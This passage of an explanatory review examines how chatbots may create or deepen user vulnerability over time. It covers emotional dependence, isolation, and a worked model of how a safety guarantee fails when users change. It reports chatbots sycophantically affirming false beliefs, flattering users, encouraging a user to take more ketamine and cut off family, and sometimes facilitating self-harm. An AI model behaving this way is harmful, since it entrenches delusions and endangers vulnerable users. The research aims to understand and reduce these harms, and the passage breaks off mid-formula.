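# Vulnerability that AI systems create or deepen in their users over time

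## How a user's vulnerability changes, and what a guarantee assumes about it

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that 700 million or more people use the leading AI systems each week. Some people talk to a chatbot daily for months, about work, health, money or their marriages. A user's vulnerability is their susceptibility to harm from these interactions. It differs between people and also rises and falls within one person, and the chatbot can be one of the causes. This makes it hard to guarantee that a chatbot is safe, because the chatbot may change the people for whom its developers checked the guarantee.

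### One user over a month

Owen is an invented user, a warehouse supervisor in his forties whose marriage has just ended. On the first of the month he opens a chatbot to draft a letter to his landlord. On the third, at one in the morning after a double shift, he has it write to his ex-wife about the car, and he sends the draft without reading it through. He would have caught the sour second paragraph if he had been rested. On the ninth a call from her lawyer upsets him badly, and for that night and most of the next day he reads every ambiguous sentence as bad news, including the chatbot's. By the weekend he has calmed down. Meanwhile he has begun to talk to the chatbot every evening and has skipped two Thursdays with friends. He has also come to think that his brother helped plan the separation, and the chatbot's replies have affirmed this each time he raised it. On the thirtieth he is calm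 and has slept well, but he still talks to the chatbot every evening, sees his friends less, and suspects his brother.

These changes happen at very different speeds. Fatigue builds and clears over hours, and acute distress lasts hours to days. Emotional dependence (relying on the system for emotional support and finding it hard to cut back) develops over weeks to months, as do isolation from other people and entrenched false beliefs. These ranges are rough, and the fast changes can contribute to the slow ones. If Owen turns to the chatbot mainly when he is tired or upset, his suspicion grows when he is least able to question a reply.

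All of this combines into his vulnerability state, which is his susceptibility to harm at a given moment. That state also depends on the harm in question. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) points out that one person may resist influence on beliefs and yet be highly exposed through attachment.

The meaning of a user's messages also depends on how far apart they come. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical cases in which a user shows signs of mental-health trouble ten times. Ten signs in one conversation may only reflect curiosity about the subject, while ten spread over ten weekly sessions may indicate a riskier pattern. A system that gauges time by the amount of text may respond to both cases alike, because they contain similar amounts.

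### Lasting traits and passing states

Psychologists distinguish traits, which are lasting characteristics such as a tendency to anxiety, from states, which pass, such as Owen's bad night after the lawyer's call. Traits produce differences between people, while states produce within-person variation, or change in one person over time. Dependence fits neither label well. Someone who meets the user in the third month may mistake it for a trait, though it was absent in the first. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) warns clinicians that a person's relationship with a chatbot reflects how much they use it and how user and system have adapted to each other, and that ignoring these factors means treating the relationship as a stable trait.

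Rules that protect listed groups, such as minors or people with a psychiatric diagnosis, treat vulnerability as a fixed trait, since the provider establishes it once, often at sign-up. Xu and colleagues object that illness, divorce or unemployment can make someone vulnerable who was not so two months earlier, and that the users most at risk in a conversation often belong to no listed group. They still see a use for the list. With minors, they worry most that a chatbot will shape a child's expectations of relationships before the child can question them. The conversation may show no sign of this, so age is the only clue available. They propose that group membership raise a user's starting level of protection and that evidence from the conversation adjust it from there. This seems right, and it is easy to express in a mathematical model, where a trait can set the starting probabilities and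 a state can move away from them.

Traits and states can appear in the same data. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions (chatbots that take on a character), sorts users into four groups by psychological profile. During use, the vulnerable groups had consistently lower emotion scores than the healthy group, a difference between people. Their scores also swung more, a variation within each person. The differences persisted after use, but since the groups already differed in their psychological problems, this alone does not show that the companions caused anything lasting.

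Most of the available figures are snapshots, which don't show whether the same people remain vulnerable or different people become vulnerable over time. Bengio and colleagues report, from data published by OpenAI, that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. About 0.07%, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs consistent with an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. If the user base stayed the same for a year, the share showing signs of crisis at some point that year would be 0.07% if they were the same people every week, and about 3.6% if they were entirely new people each week. The weekly figure is consistent with any total in that range.

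*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and found evidence of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. Privacy restrictions meant that the study had to examine each conversation in isolation, so its count cannot show whether anyone became vulnerable or recovered over time.

### Vulnerability brought to the conversation and vulnerability induced by it

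Induced vulnerability is vulnerability that would not have arisen, or would have been milder, without the AI system. Owen was already separated and working double shifts before he used the system. His suspicion of his brother is harder to classify, because he may already have been slightly suspicious, and he might have dropped the idea if a friend had laughed at it. Classifying it would require knowing how the same month would have gone without the system, which nobody can observe for a single person.

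Comparing heavy users with light users does not fill the gap. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which existing vulnerability tends to drive heavier use, so heavy users could be worse off on average even if the chatbot did nothing to them. Separating the two directions of causation requires trials that assign people to different kinds or amounts of use. *Speaking to No One* (2026), an analysis of delusional involvement with chatbots, describes an "ecology of vulnerability" in which the user's psychology, the system's design and the form of its language act together, and it does not cleanly separate their effects. In this account, ordinary needs for recognition and meaning are enough to sustain long engagement. This is a plausible description of how such cases develop, but a developer still has to know how much of the vulnerability would disappear if the system behaved differently, which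 requires comparing users' outcomes under different system behavior.

*What is vulnerability and why does it matter for moral theory?* (Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds, 2014) sorts vulnerability by its source, and *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* (Jacobs, 2019) applies this taxonomy to devices meant to change behaviour. Inherent vulnerability comes with being human, because people have bodies that fail and they need others. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances, such as poverty or Owen's separation. Pathogenic vulnerability is a kind of situational vulnerability, and it can arise when a response meant to ease a vulnerability makes it worse or creates a new one. Jacobs imagines Miriam, aged 88, whose pill bottle reminds her to take her medicines and can report to her family how well she keeps to the schedule. She relies on their care,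 so she may be reluctant to refuse them the data, and the thought that they might use it to move her into a nursing home could leave her feeling more powerless. Xu and colleagues apply the idea to chatbots, where a system designed to comfort may in practice deepen dependency. Induced vulnerability is a wider notion, since it includes harm from systems that nobody meant as a remedy.

### What a guarantee is

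Here, a guarantee is a proved statement that the probability of a harmful outcome stays below a stated limit, given a stated user model and time span. It might read, "For users who behave as this model describes, harm occurs on average in fewer than 0.5% of sessions over thirty sessions." This is a stricter standard than a safety case, which Bengio and colleagues describe as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of running a system in a given setting is acceptably low. A safety case can rest on test results and expert judgment, but a guarantee requires a proof, which applies only when its assumptions hold.

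A guarantee about a chatbot's effects on people needs a user model, which is a mathematical description of how a user's state changes and what the user writes in each state. The model is needed because the probability of harm depends on who reads the chatbot's words and in what condition. If the chatbot writes, "You don't owe anyone an explanation," a woman with close friends and a pushy colleague may find that useful, while Owen, in his fourth week, may take it as one more reason not to ring his brother. Some other guarantees, such as that the chatbot never prints a certain password, need no assumption about the user, because a checker can in principle consider every possible input and look only at the output.

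Research usually simplifies by treating the user as fixed. Mitchell and colleagues note that work on single sessions often presumes a static user profile, and that common training methods optimise towards human preferences as though these never changed. Safety tests with simulated users often make a similar assumption. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports on 810 simulated conversations, grouped by the simulated user's vulnerability: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. The chatbots' concerning behaviour escalated over the turns of a conversation, more steeply for mania and psychosis than for the others. So time matters even when each simulated user has a single, fixed vulnerability. A further step is to let that vulnerability change in response to the chatbot's replies.

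There are practical reasons for treating the user as fixed. Private companies own most records of long-term use, and controlled trials typically last weeks. The assumption also makes the arithmetic easy, because every session repeats the first. It may do little damage to a guarantee that covers one short conversation, at least where slow changes are concerned, but it can do a great deal to one that covers a month.

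### A two-state example

Suppose that users are either resilient or vulnerable, and that a resilient user suffers harm in 0.1% of sessions and a vulnerable user in 5%. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. There is some evidence that risk rises with vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues found that a conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions mostly increased with factors such as the user's vulnerability.

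If 2% of users are vulnerable, average harm per session is

0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.2%.

With a fixed user model this figure holds for every session, and the guarantee of less than 0.5% follows with room to spare.

Now let the sessions themselves change people. Each session makes a resilient user vulnerable with probability 2%, and a vulnerable user recovers with probability 5%. If *v* is the vulnerable share before a session, the share afterwards is

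0.95*v* + 0.02(1 − *v*) = 0.93*v* + 0.02.

The share of vulnerable users stops changing when as many people become vulnerable as recover, which happens at *v* = 0.02 / 0.07, or 28.6%. Harm then occurs in about 1.5% of sessions on average, more than seven times the figure in the guarantee's calculation. The share approaches this level fairly quickly, since each session closes 7% of the remaining gap.

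| Session | Vulnerable share | Average harm per session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.20% |
| 5 | 8.7% | 0.53% |
| 11 | 15.7% | 0.87% |
| 31 | 25.6% | 1.35% |
| Long run | 28.6% | 1.50% |

The bound of 0.5% fails at the fifth session because the users no longer match the model of them that the proof assumes. The proof has no error, and the chatbot's replies need not have become worse.

Individual change alone would not have broken the guarantee. People become vulnerable and recover without any chatbot. If 5% of vulnerable users recover between one session and the next, and about 0.1% of resilient users become vulnerable, the vulnerable share stays at 2%, and a model that treats vulnerability as fixed still gets average harm right. The guarantee breaks when the system raises the rate at which resilient users become vulnerable from 0.1% to 2%. On that reading, the system induced 26.6 of the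 28.6 percentage points of vulnerability.

Screening users at sign-up would not help much either. In the model where vulnerability changes, a user spends on average 50 sessions resilient and then 20 vulnerable, whichever state they start in. So the 2% who were vulnerable at the start eventually suffer only about 2% of the harm.

A developer could use protective replies, which are meant to lower risk by, for example, questioning a claim or encouraging contact with other people, to slow the inflow or speed up recovery. In this example, either halving the inflow to 1% or doubling recovery to 10% would eventually bring the vulnerable share to 16.7% and harm to about 0.9%. Even improvements this large leave harm above the promised 0.5%. The example also makes the developer's task look easier than it is, because it treats the two states as plainly visible. In practice the user's state is hidden,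 and the system must infer it from what the person writes. The standard formal tool for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which actions change a state seen only through noisy signals.

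## Emotional dependence and isolation after weeks or months of use

The two-state example assumed, for illustration, that each session made a resilient user vulnerable with probability 2%. Researchers have followed real users for between one week and a year to see whether chatbots make people lonelier, more dependent or more isolated. Trials that assigned people to use a chatbot have mostly found no effect on average loneliness. Observational studies have often found that heavier use is associated with worse outcomes. Both findings can be true, and how much of this vulnerability counts as induced depends on how we reconcile them.

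### Trials that assign people to a chatbot

In the largest of these trials, Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it, or about eleven per person per day. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

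The assigned conditions made no significant difference to these outcomes. Whatever their condition, participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent, and they socialised less. This second result doesn't come from the random assignment, because participants decided for themselves how much to talk beyond the minimum. Long conversations may have made people lonelier, lonely people may have talked for longer, or a bad month may have caused both. The null result applies only to differences between kinds of use. Every participant used the chatbot, so the trial could not compare a month of use with a month without.

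Two other trials did include people who used no companion chatbot. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes one in which psychologists assigned 296 first-semester university students to spend two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student every day, messaging a supportive chatbot, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among the students who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students sent eight to ten messages a day to either the peer or the chatbot, so a lack of effort does not explain the difference. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which reports the other trial, found that using a companion chatbot for 21 days had no significant effect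 on people's social health or relationships.

Over two or three weeks, a daily chat did little to relieve loneliness and did not visibly cause it. This gives developers limited reassurance, because the student trial could easily have missed an effect as large as the one that violated the guarantee in the two-state example. At that example's illustrative rates, the vulnerable share of a group would rise from 2% to about 19% after 14 daily sessions. If each newly vulnerable student became lonelier by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores spread), the group's average loneliness would rise by only 0.17 standard deviations. With about 99 students per group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations or more.

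### A year of loneliness and chatbot use

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia for twelve months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that the 2,149 participants could answer up to four surveys, four months apart, about how often they had used chatbots socially, for instance to get advice on life decisions or to have regular conversations. At each survey, between 26% and 30% reported some social use. Because the researchers questioned the same people repeatedly, they could check whether loneliness or chatbot use changed first.

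Whether chatbot use predicted later loneliness depended on how loneliness was measured. When the measure was a single question about emotional isolation, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people whose use increased felt more isolated four months after that. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but more use did not predict a significant fall in connection.

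In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn argues that social connection is closer to a stable part of someone's self-image, so a few months of chatbot use should affect passing feelings of isolation first. This fits the distinction between traits and states. If she is right, a study using only trait-like measures could miss real changes. The result could also be due to chance. The analysis was exploratory, and with two measures and two directions to test, one result out of four could easily come out differently in another sample. The researchers also urge caution.

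Folk told 404 Media that the effects are small and about equal in both directions. He warned against calling them a "spiral", because something else in a person's life might raise both loneliness and chatbot use. Participants reported some events that might do this, such as a move, a breakup or the birth of a child. These events did not lead to more chatbot use, so they are a poor explanation, but a less obvious change, such as friends growing distant, could still be responsible. Only 979 participants completed all four surveys. If those whose lives were going badly were more likely to drop out, the study would understate how much people changed.

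*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) addresses the same problem using Reddit posts. It matched users of companion chatbots with similar people and compared how the two groups' writing changed over time. The companion users expressed more emotion and grief and focused more on other people, but they also wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Matching removes only the differences that show up in the data. A person whose life has started to go wrong may download a companion before posting about their troubles, and the later posts would then look like an effect of the companion.

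### How reliance grows out of ordinary tasks

Owen first opened the chatbot to write to his landlord. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, heard similar histories from 18 American adults who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Over six months the researchers interviewed them, ran two focus groups, and had eight of them keep diaries for four weeks. Most participants had begun with tasks for work or school and gradually moved to talking about relationships, venting and reflecting on themselves, often without noticing. One said, "I actually don't remember how I got started." Because the study recruited people who already used chatbots this way, it shows how this shift happens but not how often.

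People's own accounts of why they use a chatbot can be misleading. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Just under 12% named companionship as their main motive, yet slightly more than half described the chatbot as something like a friend, companion or romantic partner. Of the chat sessions that some users donated, more than 80% revolved around emotional and social support. Among users with small social networks, intense use was associated with lower well-being, most strongly when companionship was the main motive. Other intense users, who found their use meaningful or took pride in it, had high well-being scores. These correlations come from a single survey and do not show that the chatbots lowered anyone's well-being.

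*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the MIT and OpenAI trial and provides better evidence that ordinary conversation changes people. Participants were asked at the start and end of the trial whether they would prefer to talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. Among people assigned to personal conversations, the preference for humans fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. With open-ended conversations, the preference for humans fell by 5.4% and the preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among people who discussed non-personal topics.

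Because participants were randomly assigned what to discuss, these differences are harder to attribute to other causes than the link between heavy use and loneliness. But Shi and colleagues report only error bars for the changes, with no significance test of the differences between groups, and people may not act on a stated preference. The same assignment had no significant effect on how much people socialised. A month may be too short for a changed preference to end a friendship, or the preference may never have that effect.

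Shi and colleagues expect people's reliance on AI to grow through path dependence, meaning that early choices make later ones more likely. For example, someone gets a warm reply at midnight, decides AI can offer more than they thought, and turns to it first the next time. Friends are sometimes asleep or distracted, so going back to them starts to seem like more trouble. One user interviewed for *Beyond Her* described a similar experience of feeling comforted during a chat, then noticing a preference for talking to the character over talking to people, and feeling bad about it.

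Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user, may speed up emotional dependence and isolation. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. This is evidence that flattery makes people want to return, but wanting to return after a short exchange is very different from finding it hard to stop. For longer exposure, Vecchione and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which sustained use of sycophantic AI was associated with declining satisfaction in interactions with people, and in which AI displaced close relationships as a preferred source of advice. They also cite a finding that training a model to be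 warm makes it more sycophantic, and more so when users disclose that they are vulnerable. If that is right, sycophancy increases when it is more harmful to the user.

### Relief during use, and what happens afterwards

The case for companion chatbots rests on a real effect, which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School describes in the Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI*. People feel less lonely after talking to a chatbot designed to be caring, and the loneliest benefit most. The effect recurs each day for a week, but people do not start the next day any less lonely than they started the first. This would explain why the student trial found so little. If each day's relief is gone by morning, someone can feel better after every conversation for two weeks and still give the same answers on a loneliness questionnaire at the end as they did at the start.

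De Freitas cautions that his tests measured what the technology can do, and that a commercial app built on it may have other incentives. Still, talking to Replika, a popular commercial companion app, seems able to make people less lonely, according to research covered in PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*.

*Beyond Her* also looked at what happens when people stop using a companion. Its 102 participants, all in Australia and all experienced users of role-play companions, talked to one for about ten minutes a day for seven days and then went without for seven. Mood tended to rise within each day's session in all four groups, though not significantly in the group with high social anxiety. That group's mood declined significantly between the first day and the sixth. In the other two vulnerable groups, scores on a standard depression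 questionnaire fell during the week of use. Scores in one of these, the "mild distress" group, rose again after the companion was gone, which the authors call a rebound.

The evidence for the rebound, which has attracted attention because it looks like withdrawal, is thin. The group had only ten members. The paper reports a test statistic of 1.05 with a p-value of 0.040, but a statistic of 1.05 would normally give a p-value of about 0.29. If the statistic is correct, the rise could easily be chance. The study also had no comparison group without a companion, so it cannot separate the effect of use from ordinary ups and downs. Even if the rebound is real, the participants may simply have lost a source of relief and returned to where they were before the study. It would be induced vulnerability only if stopping left them worse off than if they had never started.

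### The loop, link by link

Together these studies suggest a loop in which a lonely person turns to a chatbot, finds relief, spends less time with other people, becomes lonelier, and uses the chatbot more. Stanford HAI describes a similar cycle as a risk. The evidence is much stronger for some steps in the loop than for others.

| Link | Main evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness leads to more chatbot use | Folk and Dunn, on both measures | Correlation over time |
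| Chatbot use brings brief relief | De Freitas's tests | Short-term tests |
| Agreeable replies bring people back | Cheng and colleagues | Experiment, but on willingness to return |
| Chatbot use reduces human contact | Fang and colleagues on heavy users; Shi and colleagues on preferences | Correlation; stated preferences after random assignment |
| Less human contact means more loneliness | The student trial, where added contact reduced loneliness | Experiment on the reverse change |

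The fourth link, that people talk to AI instead of other people, matters most, because without it the chatbot is at worst a comfort that wears off. Folk thinks people do talk to AI when talking to a person would have been more rewarding. That is plausible because people have limited time, but at least one experiment suggests that using AI can encourage human contact. In work described by the Association for Psychological Science, Dunn and her colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half of them prepared for it with an AI, and the other half used an AI for something irrelevant. Those who had practised were more likely to have the conversation.

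So the effect on human contact probably depends on what the chatbot does. If Owen uses it to rehearse a phone call to his brother, he may make the call. If he asks whether his brother betrayed him and the chatbot sympathetically agrees, he probably won't. This somewhat supports protective replies that encourage contact with other people. But the experiment looked at a single conversation, so it does not show that such replies would sustain someone's friendships over several months.

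A weak loop of this kind slows recovery without making loneliness and chatbot use grow indefinitely. Suppose, again for illustration, that 70% of any rise in loneliness or in chatbot use persists to the next survey, and that a one-unit rise in either adds 0.1 units to the other. If something raises both by the same amount, 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 of the rise remains at the next survey, compared with 0.7 without the loop. After a year, or three intervals of four months, about half of the rise is left (0.8³ ≈ 0.51) instead of about a third (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). The rise would grow without limit only if the two numbers added up to more than 1, and small effects like those Folk describes do not suggest that. Slower recovery still matters, because in the two-state example it was enough on its own to raise the long-run share of vulnerable users.

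### How many people, and whether to call it attachment or addiction

OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment, which is roughly a million people if ChatGPT has 700 million weekly users. OpenAI first described worrying patterns with advice from clinicians, such as exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. It then estimated from users' conversations how many people fitted the description. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in the method could change the figure considerably.

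The estimate counts only people whose writing suggests attachment, so it leaves out anyone who depends on the chatbot without showing it in words. It also doesn't separate people who were attached to begin with from those who became attached through use. It is compatible with the trials, because at that rate a study of 981 people would include one or two such users in any given week, far too few to affect an average. The estimated rate is also far lower than the rate of emotional use in general. Shi and colleagues cite a national US survey in which about a quarter of users had turned to AI for emotional support.

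Researchers disagree about whether "attachment" is the right word. A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* concludes that research has established neither true attachment to chatbots nor a distinct addiction to them. Psychologists define an attachment as a lasting bond with a particular figure whom a person seeks out when distressed and whose absence causes distress. Addiction usually means losing control over a behaviour and continuing it despite serious harm, often with withdrawal after stopping. A high score on a dependence questionnaire after four weeks is not enough to show either, and the rebound in *Beyond Her* is too uncertain to count as withdrawal.

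Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, argues in the Harvard Gazette that if the relief is gone by the next morning and the person seeks it again, this suggests the technology is addictive. That pattern is consistent with addiction but doesn't establish it, because hunger also returns every day and meals aren't considered addictive. Dunn's comparison is with potato chips, which are reasonable to eat if you are starving and have nothing else, but a poor replacement for proper food.

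Many of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed were in roughly that position. They knew the risks and carried on. Some had lost their insurance or faced months on a waiting list, and one could not afford even a reduced rate for therapy. Such use can look like addiction, but Vecchione and colleagues conclude that apparent over-reliance may reflect the failure or absence of other support.

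"Emotional dependence" covers both users who have lost control of their use and users who have no other source of support. The two groups need different protective replies, since urging the second to log off would leave them with less support. Researchers could help distinguish the groups by asking a random half of regular users to stop for a month, then recording how they felt and whom, if anyone, they talked to instead.

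## How conversation amplifies false beliefs and psychiatric symptoms

Owen came to suspect his brother during a month in which his chatbot kept agreeing with him. Some real users have developed much more extreme beliefs. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was living in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts his story and reports that the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel chatbots have harmed them, had documented almost 300 similar cases.

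The press often calls this "AI psychosis". In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) prefer "AI delusions", because psychosis also includes symptoms such as hallucinations and disorganised speech. A delusion is a belief that does not change in the face of conflicting evidence. A chatbot's agreement might strengthen such a belief, or the belief might have grown just as much anyway. The agreement induces vulnerability only in the first case.

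### The feedback-loop hypothesis

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose that users and chatbots can amplify each other's statements. Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. When a user voices a worry, the chatbot tends to validate it, partly because developers train chatbots on human ratings and people rate agreement highly. Like most people, the user gives extra weight to whatever fits an existing belief, so they become more confident and state the worry more strongly. The chatbot's next reply draws on this stronger statement and so goes further too.

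The hypothesis predicts that some users are in more danger than others. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Socially anxious people may prefer a chatbot because it cannot reject them, which would give them fewer chances to test their ideas on someone who might disagree.

To illustrate the loop, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations of ten turns each. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user with a set level of paranoia. The user opened by asking whether coworkers had deliberately left them out of lunch. Another copy played the chatbot, with one of six personas that ranged from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. The chatbot's paranoia predicted the user's in the next message (coefficient 0.374), and the user's predicted the chatbot's (0.450), after adjustment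 for each speaker's own earlier paranoia.

The simulated user and chatbot influenced each other to a roughly similar degree. But GPT-4o-mini wrote both roles and scored the results, so the coefficients describe how this model continues a paranoid conversation. A real user might have laughed at the chatbot or asked the colleagues. Dohnány and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

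### How a sycophantic chatbot can mislead an ideal reasoner

One might expect only careless or unwell users to fall into such a loop. Chandra and colleagues test this with a mathematical model of a user who reasons perfectly from what she hears. She is unsure about one yes-or-no fact, for instance whether vaccines are safe. In the model they are safe, and she starts out 50% confident of it. Each round of conversation has four steps:

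1. The user states an opinion, which the model draws at random according to her current confidence. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of favouring the truth and a 40% chance of favouring the falsehood.
3. The bot selects what to report. An impartial reply reports one of the two pieces, chosen at random, truthfully. A sycophantic reply reports whatever will most increase her confidence in the opinion she has just stated, even if the bot has to make it up. The sycophancy parameter, π, is the probability that a given reply is sycophantic.
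4. The user updates her confidence by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

She updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying her odds that vaccines are safe by how much likelier the report would be if they were safe than if they were not. A favourable report multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and an unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if she reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds. Starting from even odds, she needs twelve more unfavourable reports than favourable ones to reach the required 99 to 1, since 1.5¹¹ ≈ 86 and 1.5¹² ≈ 130.

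With an impartial bot, 60% of reports favour the truth whatever she says, and fewer than 0.8% of conversations ever fall that far behind. With a sycophantic bot, the reports depend on her own confidence in the truth, *p*:

chance that the next report favours the truth = 0.6(1 − π) + π*p*.

When π = 0.8, 52% of reports favour the truth at the start. If chance produces three more unfavourable reports than favourable ones, her confidence in the truth drops to 23%, and only 30% of the reports that follow will favour it. An early run of unfavourable reports therefore makes further ones more likely. If a user is already almost certain of the falsehood, most reports will confirm it whenever π is above 1/6.

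Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π. Even at π = 0.1, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot, and at π = 1 half of all users spiralled. No real evidence gets through at π = 1, so the opinion a user happens to state first largely determines what she ends up believing. The researchers also tried a bot that made up claims at random rather than to please the user. It caused spirals too, but fewer at every level, so sycophancy does damage beyond that of false information alone.

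They then tested two remedies. The first restricts the bot to true statements, as citing reliable sources might. The second warns the user, who now treats π as unknown and estimates it from the bot's replies as she goes.

| | User assumes an impartial bot | User suspects sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Bot can invent evidence | Spirals rise with π, up to 50% | Far fewer; above the impartial baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5 |
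| Bot reports only true evidence | Fewer, but still above baseline from π = 0.1 | Fewer again; above baseline from π = 0.2 |

A bot restricted to the truth can still cause these spirals by choosing which truths to report. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a truthful sycophant can report confirming evidence in 64% of rounds, because at least one of the two pieces of evidence will support her that often (1 − 0.6²). An impartial bot reports confirming evidence in 40% of rounds. Warnings work best when the flattery is obvious. Above π = 0.6, the warned user soon notices that the bot always agrees and stops learning from it, so spirals become rarer again. Selective truth is harder to notice, and warned users did worse with a truthful sycophant than with one that made things up.

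If a reasoner applies Bayes' rule with the right model of her source, her odds on a falsehood, averaged over all the ways the conversation could go, stay at their starting value. Odds that start at 1 to 1 can then reach 99 to 1 in at most one conversation in 99. This limit applies to the warned user, so her risk, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, is about 1% at most. That could still mean many people, given how many use chatbots. The limit does not protect the unwarned user, who is "ideal" only in that she applies Bayes' rule correctly. She wrongly assumes that the replies are independent of what she said, so she counts echoes of her own opinion as new evidence.

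Nobody has directly measured π for real chatbots, so it is unclear how far they are from the one-in-six threshold. Chandra and colleagues use a study by Fanous and colleagues to give a rough estimate of 50% to 70% for leading models, which is far above the threshold. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite another result from the same study, in which models abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases, just below the threshold. The mathematical model may also understate the risk in cases like Owen's, because it assumes the chatbot has independent evidence, while Owen's chatbot has no information about his brother except what Owen has typed.

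Batista and Griffiths tested a similar theory on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated their confidence, and received another example from a chatbot. Most people start with a guess that is too narrow, such as "numbers that go up by two", and examples like 8, 10, 12 seem to confirm it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to chatbots that chose examples in different ways.

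| Chatbot's examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose (GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one told to confirm, although it had no instructions to please the user. This is good evidence that selective examples make people more confident without making them right. However, the task took the typical participant about five minutes, and nobody had a personal stake in the answer. A belief about one's brother, for example, could be harder to shift in either direction.

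### Nineteen chat logs and four pathways of influence

Moore and colleagues obtained chat logs containing 391,562 messages from 19 people, some through a survey seeking people whom chatbots had harmed and others through the Human Line Project. Most of the messages that the researchers could trace to a particular model involved GPT-4o. Many participants came to believe that the chatbot was sentient or that they had made scientific breakthroughs with it, and one took their own life. One participant started by writing fiction with the chatbot and later believed that it was a sentient version of a character.

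The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages. They also responded unreliably when users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. After 69 such messages, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses chat logs from 19 people, containing 390,447 messages, to estimate who influences whom. A language model labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, and it found that 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages did. A statistical model then predicts each label from the preceding messages through four pathways: chatbot to human, human to chatbot, chatbot to itself, and human to self.

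Each pathway has a running total of influence, *z*. A delusional message adds 1 to it, and the total shrinks by a constant proportion each time the speaker under influence takes a turn:

*z* now = e^(−λ) × (*z* at the previous turn + new delusional messages).

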